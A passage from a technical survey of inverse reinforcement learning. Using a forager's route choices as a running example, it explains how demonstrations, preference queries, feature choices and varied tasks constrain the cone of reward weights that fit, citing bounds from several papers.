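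Bharti and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set is NP-hard for their learner, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. Their proof uses three features. With two features, at most two half-spaces are binding, so two demonstrations always suffice, however many states there are. Their example is a game played on a board with six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The rule is to take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if several tie. Of the 15,624 possible boards, two are enough to teach the rule to a learner that scores each slot by its position and number of edges.

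One board has the best diamond in slot 1 and a diamond with one fewer edge in slot 6. Choosing slot 1 shows that an edge is worth more than five steps to the right. The other board has a tie, and choosing the rightmost tied slot shows that a step to the right is worth something. No single board can show both, because slot 1 is never the rightmost of several tied slots.

A learner can't use set cover to choose its own questions, because set cover requires the answer in advance, but it can serve as a benchmark. Brown and Niekum compared three questioning rules on a hundred ten-by-ten grids with ten features. Asking about the state where the learner was least certain of the action ended up no better than asking at random. Asking where the learner's current guess risked the largest loss of value came close to the set-cover sequence.

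They also considered a learner who knows that a teacher chose the demonstrations and can therefore draw conclusions from what the teacher left out. In a chain of states coloured orange, white and black, a single run was consistent with several policies, which ordinary inference treated as equally likely. The informed learner favoured the weights that made orange and black equally good, because a teacher who preferred one of them would have shown a more revealing run. This inference uses more than the half-space constraints, and it misleads the learner if the expert wasn't trying to teach.

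Later work uses the half-spaces in other settings. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses them to measure how well a robot's demonstration conveys its reward weights to a person, assuming that people learn roughly as inverse reinforcement learning does. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, extend set cover directly. Their algorithm first selects environments whose half-spaces complement each other, then selects feedback within them. This feedback can include comparisons, corrections and emergency stops as well as demonstrations.

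### Finding a violated inequality without a list

The list of |S|(|A| − 1) one-step inequalities is short for a small grid but far too long when there are billions of states. An observer who knows only μ_E, and not the expert's action in every state, can't write it down. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, avoid the list by using a *separation oracle*, a procedure that takes a candidate w and either confirms that w is in the set or returns an inequality that w violates and every member of the set satisfies.

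The oracle needs only a planner. It computes the best policy for the candidate w, with feature expectations μ_w, and compares w·μ_w with w·μ_E. If the two are equal, the expert's policy is optimal under w, so w lies in the cone. If w·μ_w is larger, the oracle returns the inequality

w′·(μ_E − μ_w) ≥ 0,

where w′ stands for any weights that fit. If any policy beats the expert's under w, the planner's policy does too, so a violation can't escape the check. Huang and colleagues also allow the expert to fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount ε, which is zero here.

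Suppose the observer sets the worth of a berry to 1, which excludes the zero reward, and guesses that nuts are worth nothing. The planner returns A, which is worth 4 while B is worth 3. For B to be optimal, a nut must therefore be worth at least half a berry. If the observer next guesses that a nut is worth five berries, the planner returns C, which is worth 15 while B is worth 13. This gives the upper limit of three berries per nut. When the observer guesses one berry per nut, the planner returns B. The observer has found both sides of the wedge from two failed guesses, without having to consider D.

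An inequality from the oracle always removes the candidate but may be redundant. For the weights (−1, −1), the planner returns D.

Huang and colleagues search many dimensions with the ellipsoid method, which encloses the remaining weights in an ellipsoid and tests its centre. If the centre fails, the method cuts the ellipsoid along the returned inequality and encloses the remaining part in a smaller one. The number of rounds depends on the number of features and the required precision, not on the number of policies. They combine this oracle with a similar one for the feature-expectation polytope to find the policy with the best worst-case value over all the weights that fit. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time if the planner does. Because the ellipsoid method is slow in practice, they also give a simpler iterative algorithm whose shortfall after T rounds is at most proportional to 1/√T.

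### Preference questions as cuts

An observer who can question the forager can also use comparisons that don't involve B. If the forager prefers one harvest to another, the difference between the two gives a half-space, just as a demonstrated choice does. Suppose her true weights are (1, 1), so that she ranks the routes B, A, C, D. Preferring A to C means that 4w₁ ≥ 3w₂, so a nut is worth at most 4/3 of a berry. Her full ranking leaves a wedge of 26.6 degrees, compared with 45 for the choice of B alone. If a landslide closed route B, the observer would know from the ranking that A is next best, which she couldn't learn from the demonstration alone.

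Larian and colleagues examine this difference in a small grid. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region of weights, because each one implies many inequalities while a comparison implies only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region. They prove that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller region than unlimited demonstrations. The region is strictly smaller only if there are routes below the best to rank against each other, since with only two routes both kinds of feedback give the same half-plane.

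If comparisons are chosen at random, most of them may provide little information. Larian and colleagues also tested grids containing lava, where the learner learned more from emergency stops than from random comparisons. Most of the simulated stops came just before the agent entered the lava, the most heavily weighted feature, whereas two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* chooses each question to cut the remaining region near its centre. It constructs two hypothetical outcomes whose difference vector gives the desired plane, rather than picking from recorded behaviour. For the forager, a nut is worth about 1.15 berries on the ray down the middle of the wedge, so the observer can ask her whether she would rather have 100 nuts or 115 berries. Either answer halves the wedge to 22.5 degrees. Ten such questions would narrow it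 to less than a twentieth of a degree, whereas ten comparisons fixed in advance would divide the full circle into only twenty wedges, with an average width of 18 degrees.

With more features, finding a good cut takes more work. One of the paper's methods uses the *analytic centre*, the point that maximises the product of its distances to the region's sides. The number of questions grows as n log κ, where n is the number of features and κ is n times the size of the initial region divided by the permitted error. Making the answer ten times more precise therefore adds a roughly fixed number of questions per feature. Each plane passes through the remaining region, so the observer never asks a question whose answer is already implied by earlier ones.

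The guarantee assumes that the person answers every question correctly. A single wrong answer would permanently remove the true weights from the region. Answering correctly also becomes harder as the region shrinks, because any plane that cuts a narrow cone passes close to the true weights, so the two outcomes are nearly equal in value. After five halvings, the forager would have to choose between bundles of berries and nuts that differ in value to her by at most a few percent. The paper reports no trial with people.

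## How does the choice of features change the cone?

The forager's cone is 45 degrees wide when the observer counts berries and nuts one by one. The observer could instead count nuts in pairs, weigh the whole basket, or ignore nuts. Some of these choices only express the same rewards with different weights, while others change which rewards the observer can consider.

### New units for the same rewards

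Suppose the observer replaces the feature list φ with φ′ = Mφ, where M is an invertible matrix, so that the old features can still be computed from the new ones. Averaging and adding up don't interfere with multiplying by a matrix, so the feature expectations become μ′ = Mμ. Weights w′ on the new features give the same reward as weights w on the old ones if

w′·Mφ = (Mᵀw′)·φ = w·φ,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. This holds when w = Mᵀw′, and solving for w′ gives the rule

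new cone = M⁻ᵀ × old cone,

where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Mᵀ.

If the observer counts nuts in tenths, every route yields ten times as many units of nut, and each unit is worth a tenth as much. The rays (2, 1) and (1, 3) become (2, 0.1) and (1, 0.3), and the wedge narrows from 45 to 13.8 degrees. The observer has learned nothing from the change, since a whole nut is still worth between half a berry and three berries.

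Changing the unit for nuts can make the cone as narrow as we like, but no wider than 45.6 degrees. Mixing the two features can give it any width below 180 degrees. For example, let the new features be 2 × berries + nuts and berries + 3 × nuts. Every reward in her cone is a sum of nonnegative multiples of these two, so the new cone is the whole upper right quarter of the plane.

The next table also shows the ray down the middle of each wedge and the route that an observer planning with that ray would choose in the valley where route E yields eight berries and route F yields seven nuts.

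| Features | Width of the cone | Worth of a nut on the middle ray | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berries, single nuts | 45° | 1.15 berries | F |
| Berries, pairs of nuts | 35.5° | 0.97 berries | E |
| Berries, tenths of a nut | 13.8° | 1.72 berries | F |
| 2 × berries + nuts, berries + 3 × nuts | 90° | 1.33 berries | F |

All four rows have the same demonstration and possible rewards, but the observer who counts in pairs sends her along a different route.

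An invertible matrix maps subspaces to subspaces of the same dimension and facets to facets. The change of features therefore preserves the dimensions of the cone and its lineality space, the number of facets, and which alternatives are binding. It also preserves the set of reward functions that the cone represents, and therefore every tie between policies. Angles, solid angles and centres generally change, unless M only rotates, reflects or uniformly scales the features.

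The solid angle changes because the observer draws a new circle of candidate weights in the new units. If nuts are counted in tenths, the new unit circle corresponds to an ellipse in the old weights, ten times as long in the nut direction as in the berry direction. The wedge's share of any fixed set of rewards stays the same, because a linear map multiplies all areas by the same factor. For the same reason that the solid angle changes, drawing weights uniformly at random gives a different distribution over rewards in each row of the table. Describing the cone as a range of exchange rates, such as half a berry to three berries per nut, avoids the problem.

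Measuring in tenths of a nut instead of single nuts also loosens the bound on regret, even though it narrows the cone. Besbes and colleagues bound regret by the sine of the uncertainty angle times the distance between the options' feature vectors. The change of units reduces the sine from 0.38 to 0.12 but increases the distance between E and F from 10.6 to 70.5. In single nuts, the bound for choosing F is 4.07 and the true worst case is 4.02. In tenths of a nut, with weights of length one in the new units, the bound is 8.49 and the true worst case is 4.49.

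Learning algorithms can depend on the units too. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice matches the expert's feature expectations to within a small distance, which guarantees good performance only if the true weights are small. If the observer counts nuts in hundreds, an apprentice within 0.05 of the forager's harvest may be five nuts short. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argue that it is unrealistic to rely on knowing the features precisely, and that Abbeel and Ng's method requires even their scales to be correct. Their method adjusts the weights step by step until the resulting policy resembles the expert's. It measures each step by how much it changes the policy rather than the weights, so in the limit of small steps, the sequence of policies is the same for any equivalent choice of parameters.

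One could also correct a measure of volume for the distortion, as Lazzati and Metelli do to give the cones of all deterministic policies equal volume. Turning values into rewards multiplies volumes by the determinant of I − γP_π, where P_π is the transition matrix of policy π. This factor differs between policies, so Lazzati and Metelli scale their limit on the values by the determinant to the power −1/|S|. Over |S| dimensions, this scaling divides volumes by the determinant and cancels the factor.

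Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between reward functions instead of weight vectors. They write each reward as a list with one number per state-action pair, remove the part that gives all policies the same value, and take the angle between what remains. This angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For routes A to D, the rewards on the two edges of the forager's wedge are (8, 8, 3, 0) and (4, 9, 9, 0). They are 59.1 degrees apart, whatever the unit for nuts. But the angle depends on how the actions are listed. If the observer listed route D twice, under two names, the angle would shrink to 49.2 degrees.

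Finally, the new list may contain more features than it needs. Suppose the observer adds the total number of berries and nuts as a third feature. The weights (1, 1, −1) then give zero reward on every route, so adding any multiple of them to another weight vector leaves its rewards unchanged. The cone therefore gains a dimension but still represents the same reward functions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the features to be either hand-designed reward terms or pretrained representations, in which such overlaps may be hard to spot. In the setting it studies, the best achievable value changes smoothly with the weights, and two weight vectors lead to the same behaviour exactly when the matrix of second derivatives of that value sends their difference to zero.

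### Leaving features out

An observer who drops or merges features can't recover the old ones. Let P be a matrix with fewer rows than columns, and let Pφ be the shorter feature list. Weights u on this list fit the demonstration when, for every reachable μ,

u·(Pμ_E − Pμ) ≥ 0, or equivalently
(Pᵀu)·(μ_E − μ) ≥ 0.

If a matrix P projects the polytope onto fewer features, a weight vector u is in the normal cone of the projected polytope exactly when Pᵀu is in the original cone. The vectors Pᵀu form a subspace, so projecting the polytope amounts to intersecting the original cone with that subspace.

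If the observer counts only berries, the harvests of A, B, C and D become 4, 3, 0 and 0. B's harvest is now between D's and A's, so no positive or negative weight makes B best, and only the zero weight fits. In the plane of the original weights, the berry-only weights form the horizontal axis, which the forager's wedge touches only at zero. If the observer counts only nuts, the harvests are 0, 2, 3 and 0, and again only the zero weight fits.

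Counting berries and nuts together, as pieces of food, gives totals of 4, 5, 3 and 0. Route B is best, and every positive weight fits. The slice is the diagonal through (1, 1), which runs through the inside of the wedge. If the features are merged by calories instead, and a nut has five times the calories of a berry, the totals are 4, 13, 15 and 0, so C beats B and again only zero fits. A merged feature that counts each nut as t berries leaves a ray of positive weights only if t is between 1/2 and 3. An observer who merges the features fixes the exchange rate in advance, and the demonstration can only confirm that this rate is possible.

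A wrong rate within that range still fits the demonstration, so the observer can't detect the error from it. Suppose the forager's true weights are (1, 2), so a nut is worth two berries to her. The number of pieces of food still explains her choice of B perfectly, and the cone is a single ray with an uncertainty angle of zero. But in the valley with E and F, the observer picks E because it has eight pieces and F has seven, even though E is worth 8 to her and F is worth 14.

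### A condition for collapse

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* gives a general condition under which only the zero reward fits. It applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in known features. The full value of an action, including what follows it, is then also a weighted sum of the action's features, but with different weights from the reward. For the states the expert may visit at a given step, one set contains the features of the actions the expert uses there, and a second set contains the features of all the other actions. According to the paper's Proposition 3.1, only the zero reward fits if no hyperplane separates the two sets at any step.

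The paper illustrates the effect of feature choice with an example that has two states, two actions and a single step. The expert takes action a₁ in both states. If the only feature is 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, the set of feature values is {1} for the expert's actions and {0} for the other actions, and any positive weight fits. If the feature is instead 1 for a₁ in the first state and 1 for a₂ in the second, and 0 otherwise, both sets are {0, 1} and no weight separates them. Only a weight of zero fits, because the first state requires a weight of at least zero and the second requires a weight of at most zero.

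The conclusion is right in this example, but the proposition is too strong as stated. Suppose that the expert's action has feature 3 in the first state, where the alternative has 2, and feature 1 in the second state, where the alternative has 0. No threshold separates {3, 1} from {2, 0}. Yet a weight of 1 makes the expert's action best in both states. The proof requires one dividing line for all states, when each state may have its own. The valid test pools differences within states instead of the features themselves. Only zero fits if, at every step, no nonzero w satisfies

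w·(φ(s,a_E) − φ(s,a)) ≥ 0

for every visited state s, every action a_E that the expert uses there and every action a. The differences are +1 and −1 in the paper's second example, which does collapse, and +1 and +1 in the counterexample, which doesn't.

With so few features, a single action can reduce the cone to zero. Lazzati and colleagues take the feature that is 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ and extend the example to any number of states. If the expert takes a₁ everywhere, all nonnegative weights fit. If the expert takes a₂ in one state and a₁ in the rest, only zero fits. But a weight of 1 still describes this expert almost perfectly, because when a million states are equally likely, taking a₂ in one of them lowers the expert's expected reward by only a millionth of a unit.

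An observer who believes the expert is rational can add a second feature that is 1 for a₂ in the odd state and 0 elsewhere. The usual states then require w₁ ≥ 0 and the odd state requires w₂ ≥ w₁, so the cone widens from a point to a 45-degree wedge. But an observer who may add a feature for every surprising choice can explain any deterministic behaviour, so no such behaviour can count as a mistake or as evidence that the original features were wrong.

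### Learners who see only some of the features

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a teacher who knows all the relevant features and a learner who doesn't. The learner sees Lφ instead of the feature vector φ, where L is a matrix called the learner's worldview. L may select some of the features or mix them. The learner tries to match the teacher's feature expectations after L is applied to them.

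The danger comes from the kernel of L, the differences between harvests that the learner can't see. For true weights w* of length one, Haug and colleagues define the *teaching risk* as

ρ = max w*·v, over all v in the kernel of L with length at most one.

The teaching risk ρ is the length of the part of w* that lies in the kernel. It is zero if the learner can express the true reward and one if the learner sees nothing that affects it. For a learner who sees only berries, the kernel is the nut axis, so ρ is 0.71 if the forager values berries and nuts equally and 0.95 if her weights point along (1, 3). If she values berries and nuts equally, a learner who sees only the total number of pieces has a teaching risk of zero.

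If the learner matches the teacher's visible features exactly, the difference between their harvests lies in the kernel, so their true values differ by at most ρ times the length of that difference. The berry counter can match route B's three berries by taking route A three days out of four and route D on the fourth. This learner brings home no nuts, two fewer than the forager. With weights of length one, the loss is 0.71 × 2 ≈ 1.41, which equals the bound.

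Their Theorem 1 covers learners who match the visible features only to within ε. The difference in true value is then less than

ε/σ + ρ × diameter,

where σ is the smallest factor by which L stretches any direction perpendicular to its kernel, and the diameter is the largest distance between two points of the feature-expectation polytope. The proof splits the difference between the two policies' feature expectations into a part in the kernel and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can't be longer than ε/σ, or the learner would see a mismatch larger than ε. The part in the kernel is at most as long as the diameter and costs at most ρ per unit of length. For the forager the diameter is 5, the distance from A to C, so even a perfect match gives the berry counter a bound of only 3.54.

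An optimal demonstration may not be the best one for a learner who cannot see all the features that determine the reward. In one example by Haug and colleagues, five cells stand in a row, with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The learner sees only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The teaching risk is one, because the middle cell has no reward. The optimal policy heads for the right end and alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image at the left end looks the same to the learner but earns much less reward. A teacher who alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right gives up some reward, but the only other deterministic policy that matches this demonstration alternates between the middle cell and the one to its left. The learner's worst outcome is therefore better than after the optimal demonstration.

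Haug and colleagues also prove that, if the teaching risk is above zero, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every nonzero reward that the learner can express. Their proof assumes that the set of feature expectations has a smooth boundary, where the cone at each point is a single ray. A slice of expressible weights that misses the true weights then misses the whole cone apart from zero. The result can fail for a polytope, because the cone at a corner has some width and a slice can pass through it without containing the true weights. A wider cone makes it easier to explain a behaviour with the wrong features. If a nut is worth two berries to the forager, for example, the learner who counts pieces of food has a teaching risk of 0.32 but still finds route B best.

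A companion result doesn't need the smooth boundary. It states that some reward the learner can express makes the optimal policy fall short by at most

diameter × ‖L‖ × ρ/√(1 − ρ²),

where ‖L‖ is the largest factor by which L stretches a vector. For the berry counter with equal true weights this bound is 5. The actual shortfall is one berry, since A yields four and B three.

The bounds were also loose in experiments. Haug and colleagues used grids of 20 by 20 cells with 100 features, one for each two-by-two block, and gave learners random worldviews of 1 to 100 dimensions. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, but was often high even when the risk was fairly large. Learners coped better with a high risk when future rewards counted for more, probably because it was then worthwhile to walk to a distant good cell that they could recognise.

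The teacher can lower the risk by teaching the learner a new feature, for example by installing a sensor in a car or telling a person what to look for. If the teacher could convey any feature, teaching the true reward as a feature would be enough. Haug and colleagues limit the teacher to a fixed list of candidates, and their algorithm repeatedly picks the one that lowers the teaching risk most. In 100 random grids with 70 candidate features each, this worked much better than picking at random. Simulating the learner's training for every candidate did slightly better, but took far longer and required knowing the learner's algorithm.

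### One weight for every state-action pair

If the observer gives every state-action pair its own feature, the features can represent any reward over these pairs, and the weights are the rewards themselves. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that in games, one indicator feature for each pair of actions likewise makes any reward linear, but better features may need far fewer weights.

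Every reward that fits is now a potential-shaping term minus penalties on the actions the expert doesn't take, as in the value-function certificate. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the expert's policy is the only optimal one if all the penalties are strictly positive.

If the expert's policy is deterministic and reaches every state, the cone has a simple shape. The shaping terms form a lineality space of |S| dimensions. Each of the |S|(|A| − 1) unused actions adds one ray, along which the reward for that action falls and all others stay the same. To see that these directions are independent, suppose that a shaping term and some combination of the rays add up to zero. The rays don't affect the expert's own actions, so on those actions the shaping term must be zero by itself:

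v(s) = γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a_E)v(s′) for every state s, where a_E is the expert's action there.

The largest absolute value of v is then at most γ times itself, so v is zero, and the combination of rays is zero too. With ten states and four actions, the cone consists of a ten-dimensional lineality space and thirty rays, which together span all forty dimensions, and none of the thirty inequalities is redundant.

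The forager has one state and four actions, so her cone of route rewards has a one-dimensional lineality space (the same reward on every route) and three rays, which lower the rewards of A, C and D respectively. The comparison with D is now binding, although it was redundant when the features were berries and nuts. The cone covers a quarter of all directions, because each of the four routes is equally likely to have the highest of four independent random rewards.

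With the berry and nut features, the four routes have rewards 4w₁, 3w₁ + 2w₂, 3w₂ and 0. As w₁ and w₂ vary, these lists fill a plane in the four-dimensional space of route rewards. The forager's wedge is the part of that plane inside the larger cone.

Unlike a slice, the full cone never collapses for a deterministic expert. Whatever the expert does, a reward of 1 for the chosen actions and 0 for the others makes that behaviour uniquely optimal, at least where every state has more than one available action. However, the demonstration doesn't show how the unused actions compare with each other. In a new valley, the rewards for E and F would be new unknowns that her choice of B doesn't constrain. Features let us carry information from one place to another because we assume that a berry is worth the same on every route.

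### Few features or many

Every reward that fits the demonstrations under a short feature list also fits under any longer list that includes those features. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features on the short list, using that list rules out only incorrect rewards. Otherwise, it also rules out the true reward, and this can't be detected from the width of the remaining cone.

Suppose routes A and C take three hours, B takes one hour and D takes none, and the forager dislikes walking. A berry is worth 1 to her, a nut 0.2 and an hour's walk −1. Route A is then worth 1, B 2.4, C −2.4 and D 0, so she takes B. An observer who considers only berries and nuts concludes, as before, that a nut is worth between half a berry and three berries, but the true value of 0.2 berries is outside this range. If routes E and F in the new valley are equally long, an observer who plans with the middle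 ray picks F. Not counting the walk, F's seven nuts are worth 1.4 to the forager, while E's eight berries are worth 8.

Adding walking time as a third feature brings the true weights back into the cone but leaves the observer much less certain what they are. With a berry worth 1, her choice of B now fits any nut value of −5/6 or more. At −5/6, she dislikes nuts, an hour's walk is worth −4/3, and routes A, B and D are all worth 0 to her. The observer can no longer tell whether E or F is better for her.

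Leaving out a feature can do much more harm when someone optimises the inferred reward hard. Karwowski and colleagues cite work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showing that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that depends on only some of the features that matter can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad. That result supports a long feature list, but a long list can widen the cone, and a reward chosen from a very wide cone may also neglect what matters.

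The observer can include a feature but limit its weight. Suppose it is known that the forager doesn't enjoy walking, and that she would give up at most half a berry to avoid an hour's walk. Each of these facts is a linear inequality in the weights with no constant term, so the remaining weights still form a cone. A nut is then worth between zero and four berries. This range is wider than the one without walking time, but far narrower than the one with no limit on its weight. The range is only as reliable as the limit. The forager in the example would give up a whole berry to avoid an hour's walk, which violates the limit, so her full set of weights lies outside the new cone even though her rate of 0.2 lies inside the new range.

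## How fast does the cone shrink when demonstrations come from many situations?

The forager's choice of route B leaves a wedge of 45 degrees, however often she repeats it in the same valley. A different choice can narrow the wedge. Suppose she comes to a clearing where she can pick one berry, (1, 0), or one nut, (0, 1), and she takes the nut. If her tastes are the same there, then w₂ ≥ w₁. Only the weights between (1, 1) and (1, 3) fit both choices, so the wedge narrows to 26.6 degrees.

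Every environment has its own feature-expectation polytope and its own consistent cone. If an expert has the same weights in every environment, those weights lie in all the cones, so the observer can keep just their intersection. The intersection is also a convex cone and still contains zero.

The intersection is also the normal cone of a single larger environment. If the forager walks a route and visits the clearing on the same day, her total harvest is the sum of a point in the quadrilateral and a point on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The possible sums form a polytope whose normal cone at her total, (3, 3), is the 26.6-degree wedge. The clearing adds an edge from (3, 3) to (4, 2), which produces the new side of the wedge.

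A second environment can also exclude rewards that no demonstration in the first could exclude. In the two-campsite example, one set of shaping rewards made every policy worth zero: 0 for staying by the river, −9 for moving to the grove, 1 for staying there and 10 for moving back. If a flood makes every attempt to move fail half the time, trying to reach the grove and then settling there is worth −8.2 on average under the same rewards, while staying by the river is still worth zero. A demonstration in which the forager keeps trying to cross would therefore exclude these rewards.

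### Tasks that the observer chooses

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who brings the same background preferences to many tasks, each with its own known reward. For example, a driver may be rewarded for parking but also care about not boxing in neighbouring cars. The person maximises the sum of the two rewards, and the observer wants to find the background reward, which depends only on the state.

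Because the task rewards are known, the unknown weights that fit the demonstrations need not form a cone. Suppose a token is worth 1 to the forager, and she takes one nut when she could have had half a token. Then w₂, her weight on nuts, is at least 1/2, so the weights can't all be zero. If tokens count as a third feature, the weights that fit form a cone in three dimensions, but the observer knows the token weight and only needs the slice of the cone where it equals 1. Fixing that weight also fixes the scale of the other two.

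Amin and colleagues prove that two background rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every task if and only if they differ by a constant. To remove this ambiguity, they set the reward of one reference state to zero. The rewards of the other states lie between −1 and 1.

If the observer can choose the tasks, a binary search finds all these rewards at once. From every state except the reference state, the person can stay forever or move to the reference state and stay there. The starting state is random, and the observer sees how often the person's policy occupies each state. If the person stays in state s, the state's background reward plus its task reward is at least zero, and if the person leaves, the sum is at most zero.

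Suppose the background reward of a state is 0.3. With a task reward of 0 the person stays, so the background reward is at least 0. With −0.5 the person leaves, so it is at most 0.5, and with −0.25 the person stays, so it is at least 0.25. Each task halves the remaining interval for every state simultaneously. After ten tasks, the midpoint of each interval is within 0.001 of the true reward, whether there are ten states or a million. In general, the search takes O(log(1/ε)) tasks to reach accuracy ε. (The notation O(·) leaves out constant factors.)

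Amin and colleagues note that a slightly more complex version of the proof needs no task rewards and changes only the environment. The boundaries of its inequalities again all pass through zero, so this version can determine the background reward only up to scale.

The observer has less control if the environment is fixed and only the task rewards can vary. In that case, no choice of task rewards reveals anything about the background reward along the lineality space, where all policies have the same value. Amin and colleagues measure how far an environment is from this problem by its *spread*, which is small if the policies' feature expectations barely vary in some direction. (Formally, it is the smallest singular value of the centred table of feature expectations, with one row per feature.) With K policies and d features, some sequence of O(d² log(d/ε)) tasks determines every weight to within

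ε√((K − 1)/2) / spread.

The paper assumes that the absolute values of each policy's features sum to at most one. If we divide the forager's harvests by five to meet this condition, her four routes have a spread of 0.48, and the error is at most 2.6ε.

### Tasks that someone else sets

Usually the learner can't choose its tasks. In the second setting that Amin and colleagues study, an adversary picks each task and the learner proposes a policy. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than ε, it counts as a mistake, and the person reveals the feature expectations of an optimal policy. Otherwise the learner gets no demonstration.

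The learner uses the ellipsoid method, as Huang and colleagues do, and plans with the centre c of the ellipsoid that holds the remaining weights. Suppose that it makes a mistake, and let v be the person's feature expectations minus its own. If w is the person's true weight vector and r the known task weights, then

The learner's policy was a mistake, so (w + r)·v > ε. That policy was optimal under c + r, so (c + r)·v ≤ 0.

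Subtracting the second line from the first gives (w − c)·v > ε. The true weights therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre c, and the learner can discard the half of the ellipsoid on the other side. In d dimensions, the new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one.

The volume can't shrink forever, because weights very close to w always survive. Any discarded weight vector u has (u − c)·v < 0, so (w − u)·v > ε. Since the absolute values in v sum to at most 2, some entry of u differs from the same entry of w by more than ε/2. Comparing the first ellipsoid with the smallest possible last one gives at most

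2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, which is O(d² log(d/ε)). With eight features and ε = 0.1, this is 680 mistakes, and making ε ten times smaller adds about 330 more.

Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force Ω(d log(1/ε)) mistakes on average, where Ω(·) means "at least, up to a constant factor". The adversary draws each weight at random between −1 and 1 and tests one weight at a time. In each task the learner chooses between doing nothing and an action that involves only that weight, and the task reward places the decision threshold at the midpoint of the weight's remaining interval. The learner is wrong half the time, and each answer halves that interval. Going through all d weights produces about d/2 mistakes, and the adversary can do this about log(1/ε) times. The binary search avoids the factor d because each of its tasks tests every state at once.

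The gap between d² and d comes from using ellipsoids. Suppose the learner instead keeps the exact region of possible weights and plans with its centroid. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any cut through the centroid removes at least 1/e of the volume, whatever the dimension. The rest of the argument still works, and the limit on mistakes becomes about 2.2 d ln(4/ε), or 64 in the same example. But computing the centroid of a region with many sides takes far more computation than updating an ellipsoid.

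People usually show single runs instead of exact feature expectations. Amin and colleagues let the person take over in the state where the learner erred, because a run from the start might never reach it. Single runs are noisy, so the learner combines a batch of them before each cut. The limit on the number of mistakes then grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

None of these limits guarantees that the learner finds the weights. If the adversary repeats the same valley every day, the learner makes at most one mistake and can copy the forager from then on, but her cone stays 45 degrees wide. Amin and colleagues prove that the centre is within ε of the true weights once no possible task could cause another mistake, but a learner that doesn't choose its tasks may never reach that point.

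### Situations drawn at random

Fatemi and colleagues study an expert who faces T one-off choices in situations drawn independently from the same distribution, rather than chosen to help or hinder the learner. The learner keeps the normalised weight vectors that fit all T choices and picks the one that minimises some convex function, such as the squared length. They ask how often the expert's next choice will not be optimal under the learner's weights.

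In the simplest case, the observer knows that a berry is worth 1 to the forager and always uses the smallest nut value that fits her choices so far. Each choice sets a lower or upper limit on the nut value, so the estimate is the highest lower limit so far. After T choices, the next one contradicts the estimate only if it sets a lower limit above it, which means that the highest lower limit among all T + 1 choices comes from the last one. Because the situations arrive in random order, the chance of this is at most 1/(T + 1).

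With d weights the argument is similar. A demonstration is a *support constraint* if removing it changes the learner's chosen weights. There are at most d of them, because d planes are enough to pin down a point in d dimensions. (If the normalisation fixes one weight, d − 1 are enough.) Now draw T + 1 situations and hide one at random. If the expert's hidden choice is not optimal under the weights chosen from the other T, then including it would change those weights, so it is a support constraint of the full set. At most d of the T + 1 demonstrations are support constraints, so the average chance of a mismatch is at most

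d/(T + 1).

Fatemi and colleagues reach the same figure from an existing theorem about randomly drawn constraints, which also limits how unlucky the learner can be. The probability that the mismatch rate exceeds ε is at most the probability of getting fewer than d heads in T tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. From this they derive a simpler bound. If T is at least 2(d + log(1/β)), then with probability at least 1 − β the mismatch rate is at most

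(2/T)(d + log(1/β)),

where log is the natural logarithm. For eight features, 1,000 demonstrations and β = 0.05, log(1/β) is about 3.0, and the bound is 2 × 11.0/1,000, or about 2.2 percent. The coin-toss formula itself gives about 1.3 percent, and the bound on the average is 0.8 percent.

Here a mismatch means that the expert's choice isn't optimal under the learner's weights. Even without a mismatch, the weights may tie the expert's choice with much worse options, as in the example with two dials. Fatemi and colleagues show that the same bound covers the learner's actual choices if the learner uses the incenter, which avoids ties. This requires the cone to have an interior, which it always does if every situation offers finitely many options and one of them is strictly best for the expert. In their simulations of choices among fifteen options, with 5, 10 and 20 features, the mismatch rate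 fell roughly in proportion to 1/T, and the incenter did best of the rules tested throughout.

The mismatch bound doesn't require the cone to become narrow either, since the randomly drawn situations could all be the same valley. How fast the cone narrows depends on how much the situations vary. Suppose each day offers the forager two options whose difference points in a random direction. Each choice then shows which side of a random line through zero her true weights lie on. After T choices, the wedge around those weights is on average 360/(T + 1) degrees wide, which is 36 degrees after nine choices and 3.6 degrees after 99. If the observer always plans with the same edge of the wedge, the next prediction is wrong with probability 1/(T + 1). Planning with the middle ray halves that probability.

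No learner can improve on the d/T rate in general. Fatemi and colleagues prove two lower bounds. The first applies to every learner, but the hardest problem may depend on the learner and on the number of demonstrations. The second uses a single problem for all T ≥ d, but applies only to learners that choose among the fitting weights by maximizing or minimizing a fixed linear function. Such a learner always chooses a corner of the region of fitting weights.

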